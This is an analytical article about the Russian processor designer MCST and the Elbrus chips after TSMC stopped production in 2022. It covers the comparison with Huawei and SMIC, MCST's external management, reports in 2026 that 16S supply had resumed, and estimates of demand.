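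For servers, a factory that opened in 2030 would mostly bring back processors that MCST first showed between 2015 and 2018. Sberbank had already found the eight-core chips inadequate in 2021. The older processors would suit buyers who need Russian manufacture more than speed. MCST would also have more room for a new design than at 90 nm. According to Tom's Hardware, MCST expects to be the first to deliver a high-performance processor from a Russian plant. Trushkin ruled out making chips with Intel's x86 instruction set there because no one would grant the rights.

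### Huawei had a foundry at home

Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, lost access to TSMC in 2020, when the US extended its foreign direct product rule to chips made to Huawei's designs. Like MCST, Huawei designed advanced chips but had no factory to make them. But China had SMIC, a large foundry with modern imported equipment, and in 2023 Huawei launched a phone with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC.

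Huawei also had to adapt its designs to a less mature process. Its 2025 AI chip, the Ascend 910C, has two logic dies (separate pieces of silicon) of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 2026 Ascend 950 has two of about 400 square millimetres each. The research group Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably made the dies smaller because it now relies more on SMIC, where large dies would more often contain a defect.

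The same group estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, which together will have less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's output. The Ascend 950 has about half the arithmetic performance of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. So SMIC has kept Huawei in business at considerable scale, but several years behind Nvidia.

Many of the logic dies in Huawei's 910C chip came from TSMC, and Huawei stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of foreign silicon and memory in 2024 and 2025. This affects what its data centres show about Chinese manufacturing. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), which Epoch AI published in November, uses satellite images to estimate the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia at the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about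 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, although Horinger is probably among the largest in China. Nearly all of Horinger's chips are 910Cs, so much of its silicon may be Taiwanese.

SMIC also depends on foreign machines, and Epoch AI doesn't expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. But when Huawei needed a replacement for TSMC, SMIC already had modern foreign machines and engineers who knew how to use them. Russia's Mikron had a 90 nm line, and its one attempt to make an Elbrus processor there had gone badly.

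MCST had little hope of moving to SMIC in 2022, as Huawei had, because the United States had threatened to shut the foundry down if it supplied Russia. Huawei has no chips to spare either. In September 2026 it shelved plans to sell its AI processors abroad because Chinese demand exceeded supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). A 16 nm Elbrus order would compete less directly for capacity, since Huawei's AI chips need SMIC's most advanced processes.

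## MCST after the halt and the reported return of supply in 2026

www1.ru's *Russia Lacks Spare Servers with "Elbrus" Microprocessors* (2024) reports that by November 2024 MCST had told the Interior Ministry, which ran more than 400 Elbrus servers, that new Elbrus processors were not yet in production and that the existing ones had all gone to customers. MCST's statement is the clearest sign of when its stock ran out, although customers and board makers may still have had chips.

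MCST had little financial cushion. In 2018, the last year for which it disclosed results, it made a net profit of 40 million roubles on revenue of 2.08 billion, according to www1.ru, a margin of just under 2%. But it kept a design team. Trushkin's 2025 slides list a staff of 450, 340 of them in research and development. The slides also advertise support and consulting, which MCST can sell without new chips.

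### External management by a competitor

In autumn 2024 the Ministry of Industry and Trade put MCST under the external management of Elvis, which develops the Skif mobile processors and had joined MCST's 2021 appeal to the government. Elvis received management powers but no shares, according to www1.ru (2024). Kim has a controlling stake in MCST, according to Kommersant.

The ministry confirmed the transfer in comments to the business daily Vedomosti. The ministry's press service said the aim was to stabilise the company and preserve the Elbrus architecture. The usual explanation for the transfer, that MCST had failed to fulfil a state defence order, is less certain. www1.ru treats the failure as fact in the body of its report, but its headline cites media sources and says only that this "could be" the reason. The failure might have concerned research and development or some other task. In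 February 2026 the same outlet's headline on MCST's change of chief still referred to "rumours" of missed deadlines.

In June 2026 www1.ru reported more specifically that the ministry had stepped in because there were no new batches of processors. This is compatible with a missed defence order, since a company without a foundry can't deliver new hardware, and even a development project can stall without samples to test. But none of these accounts identifies the order or what MCST owed, so the link to the 2022 halt is plausible but undocumented.

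Lateness alone probably doesn't explain the ministry's decision, because Elvis was late too. In March 2026 the ministry fined Elvis 32.3 million roubles over a 1.58-billion-rouble contract for chips to replace models from the American company Texas Instruments, according to www1.ru (2026). The fine was about 2% of the contract's value. Elvis was due to finish preliminary tests of the prototypes in November 2020 but finished them in March 2024, 1,204 days late. Only about half a year after those tests ended, the ministry put Elvis in charge of MCST. The ministry may have been more worried about MCST's survival than about any single deadline.

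The Association of Developers and Manufacturers of Electronics objected to the arrangement and asked the defence minister, Andrei Belousov, and a first deputy prime minister for an investigation. The conflict of interest was obvious, since Elvis would gain access to a rival's plans and customers while the two companies competed for state money. The ministry could reply that few other firms were competent to run a processor designer. But Elvis had no obvious way to solve MCST's main problem, because it is also a design centre and the US had added it to the Entity List on the same day as MCST.

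By the end of 2025 the state had ended external management so that MCST could be sold. www1.ru does not name a buyer. CNews, a Russian technology news site, lists MCST under Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, in its company directory, which may hint at the buyer but doesn't confirm a sale.

Andrei Pimenov replaced Kim as chief executive on 23 January 2026, shortly after Elvis lost its formal powers at MCST. Pimenov had been Elvis's director of marketing and public relations, and had also headed Elvis-Komponent since 2024. It is unclear how his appointment fits with Kim's reported controlling stake. Anton Semiletov, who ran Elvis throughout the external management, was replaced in July 2026, according to CNews' *В российском разработчике мобильных процессоров сменился гендиректор* (2026).

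### The June 2026 report

On 19 June 2026, CNews' *В России реанимировано производство «железа» на «Эльбрусах»* reported that MCST had resumed production and was again bringing chips into Russia. CNews cited four unnamed sources, two at electronics manufacturers and two senior managers at microelectronics companies. They said the chips came from a factory in a "friendly" country, which CNews did not identify.

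The deliveries consisted of thousands of Elbrus-16S chips and dozens of Elbrus-2S3 chips, according to the summary by www1.ru. MCST did not comment. One source told CNews that the company had resumed work with electronics manufacturers in spring 2026 and was ready to supply them with chips to adapt to their devices. This suggests that many customers were still designing boards.

The evidence is stronger for the deliveries than for the production. An electronics manufacturer would know whether MCST had offered it chips, but might not know where or when they were made. The managers at chip companies might know more about the factory, or might be repeating what they had heard in the industry. The www1.ru article is not independent confirmation, because it relies on the same CNews sources.

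MCST's silence is weak evidence about whether the report is true. A foundry that supplied the company would risk American penalties, so MCST would have good reason to say nothing even if the report were true.

### New wafers or old stock

"Production" in a friendly country could mean that a foundry there had made new wafers. It could also loosely describe a plant packaging wafers that TSMC had made before the halt, or a dealer obtaining finished chips.

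A few thousand chips is too small an order to show whether they were newly made or had been in storage since 2022. Even if the 16S filled a whole exposure field, a 300 mm wafer would have room for about 60 of them. If half worked, 3,000 good chips would take 100 wafers, or four standard boxes. A foundry could make that many in one modest run, and a warehouse could just as easily have held them.

The history of the 16S suggests new production rather than old stock. Series manufacture was only due to start in 2022, so thousands of old chips are unlikely to have existed unless TSMC had begun a large batch just before the halt. A release of stranded stock would probably also have included the eight-core chips that TSMC had been making for years, but CNews names only the two 16 nm processors in its summary of the deliveries.

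The main argument against new production is that moving the design to another foundry would have taken a lot of work. Four years is long enough, but MCST spent more than one of them under outside control and had little profit to fund the move. If it did move the design, the tape-out was probably in 2025 at the latest, since thousands of chips had arrived by June 2026 and making the wafers alone would have taken months. Elvis would then have been in charge for at least some of the work, and Pimenov would have arrived after most of it was done.

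On balance, new wafers seem somewhat more likely than old stock, but the evidence is too thin for much confidence.

Neither theory easily explains why there are only dozens of 2S3 chips. A two-core chip should be small enough for well over a hundred to fit on one wafer, so dozens is less than a normal wafer's output. They could be engineering samples, the working chips from a batch with many defects, or leftovers from before the halt.

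The delivery figures don't show the yield, which is the share of chips on a wafer that work. Three thousand working chips might come from 60 wafers or from 600, at very different cost. No delivery schedule has been published, so the report could describe a single batch or a continuing contract. The supply could also end quickly if the US identified the factory.

### The Sitronics server

Less than three weeks after the CNews report, the Russian technology company Sitronics Group announced prototypes of a server for critical information infrastructure with two Elbrus-16S processors. CNews' *Sitronics Group разработала опытные образцы высокопроизводительного сервера на базе российского процессора «Эльбрус-16С»* (2026) gives a clock speed of up to 2 GHz and up to 16 working cores per chip.

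MCST was openly involved this time. MCST engineers tested the server in their laboratories, and Trushkin praised the server's expansion options compared with other 16S platforms, according to Frontier India's *Russia Unveils Powerful New Elbrus-16S Server*. The server takes up to 2 terabytes of memory and 24 drives, and succeeds a Sitronics model based on the eight-core 8SV. CNews' *Разработанный Sitronics Group сервер на процессоре «Эльбрус-16С» успешно прошел тестирование* (2026) reports that in September it passed tests with the Russian operating system Alt Server.

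So working 16S chips had reached at least one outside manufacturer, Sitronics, which was preparing a product around them. That supports the claim that MCST was working with electronics makers again. But prototypes need only a few processors, and Sitronics could have built them with samples from before the halt. The stated speed of 2 GHz doesn't help to date the chips, because MCST had planned that speed for the TSMC version.

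In June 2024, with TSMC's production stopped and no replacement reported, Rostec announced the MP21, a computer on a single board 95 mm square with an Elbrus-2S3. Tom's Hardware's *Russian chipmaker unveils Raspberry Pi competitor despite US sanction woes* noted that TSMC had made no Elbrus chips since 2022. A prototype in 2026 could likewise appear without new processors, so it does not by itself show that supply has returned. Sales of the Sitronics server in the hundreds would be much stronger evidence, because they would require more chips than MCST is likely to have had as samples.

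### The Soyuz-5 rocket

In September 2026 Dmitry Bakanov, head of the Russian space agency Roscosmos, said that the control system of the new Soyuz-5 rocket used an eight-core Elbrus processor in place of a foreign one. Roscosmos had to develop the surrounding hardware and software itself. Bakanov said the change reduced energy use and sped up data transfer, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Новые технологии для российского космоса* (2026). He did not make clear whether the processor was on board or in ground equipment.

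The announcement came three months after the CNews report, but the rocket had first flown on 30 April, almost two months before it. Roscosmos must have had the processor well before the launch to develop and test the system. The processor Bakanov called "absolutely new" was presumably new only to the rocket, because the eight-core Elbrus chips are older 28 nm designs, not the 16 nm chips in the reported deliveries.

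Bakanov did not say when the processor was made. The simplest explanation is that TSMC supplied it before the halt, in which case Soyuz-5 is not evidence of renewed supply. Jin (2026), in *Новые ракеты «Союз» должны получить российские процессоры «Эльбрус» в 2027 году*, quotes him as saying that Roscosmos was working to use the same technology in two more rockets due to be built in 2027. Vedomosti's *«Союз-5» получил российский восьмиядерный процессор «Эльбрус»* (2026) gives 2027 as their launch year. Either way, two rockets need so few processors that a small reserve would be enough.

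### Baikal-S and Irtysh

Another Russian server processor, Baikal's 16 nm Baikal-S, also reappeared after the halt. In late 2024, the press reported a batch of about 1,000 chips, which would take about 33 wafers on the same cautious assumptions used for the 16S. This makes a delivery of a few thousand 16S chips more plausible, but the Baikal-S batch was small enough that it could equally have been old stock.

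Irtysh processors, by contrast, come from Tramplin Electronics, a supplier registered only in April 2025. The chips were dated to the third week of 2026. In early 2026 the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua argued that the company could not have developed a processor, found a foundry and obtained finished chips in under a year. It concluded that the Irtysh chips were almost certainly LS3C6000 processors from the Chinese designer Loongson with Cyrillic markings. The outlet has no reason to favour Russian industry, but the timetable alone is strong evidence for its argument.

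MCST could not solve its shortage by substituting Loongson chips, because software compiled for Elbrus won't run directly on them and customers would quickly notice. The 16S chips in the Sitronics server are therefore very likely to be real Elbrus processors, wherever they were made. A date on the package would narrow down their origin but not settle it, because a contractor can package a wafer years after the foundry made it.

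### Thousands of chips against the demand

A few thousand 16S processors would matter a lot to existing Elbrus users. If the Interior Ministry replaced 400 old servers with two-processor machines like the one from Sitronics, it would need 800 chips. A delivery of 3,000 would be enough for 1,500 such servers, almost a fifth of the 8,000 the minister counted in 2022 for Elbrus and Baikal together.

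The same delivery would hardly change which processors most of the government uses. About 97% of equipment in government agencies runs on Intel processors and 2% on AMD, according to www1.ru, which leaves about 1% for other suppliers. Stanislav Poplavsky, director of strategic development at the electronics company Fplus, said that uncertainty about volumes had kept the regulator from encouraging purchases of Russian electronics. The renewed deliveries can remove that obstacle only if buyers know how many chips will come next year, and nobody has published a figure.

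MCST also has a project to build a network of regional control centres for the security agencies. The project will need about a million domestically produced chips, according to www1.ru, though that number may include memory and other circuits as well as Elbrus processors. If even a tenth of the chips were 16S processors, MCST would need 100,000 of them, or more than 3,300 wafers at 30 good chips per wafer.
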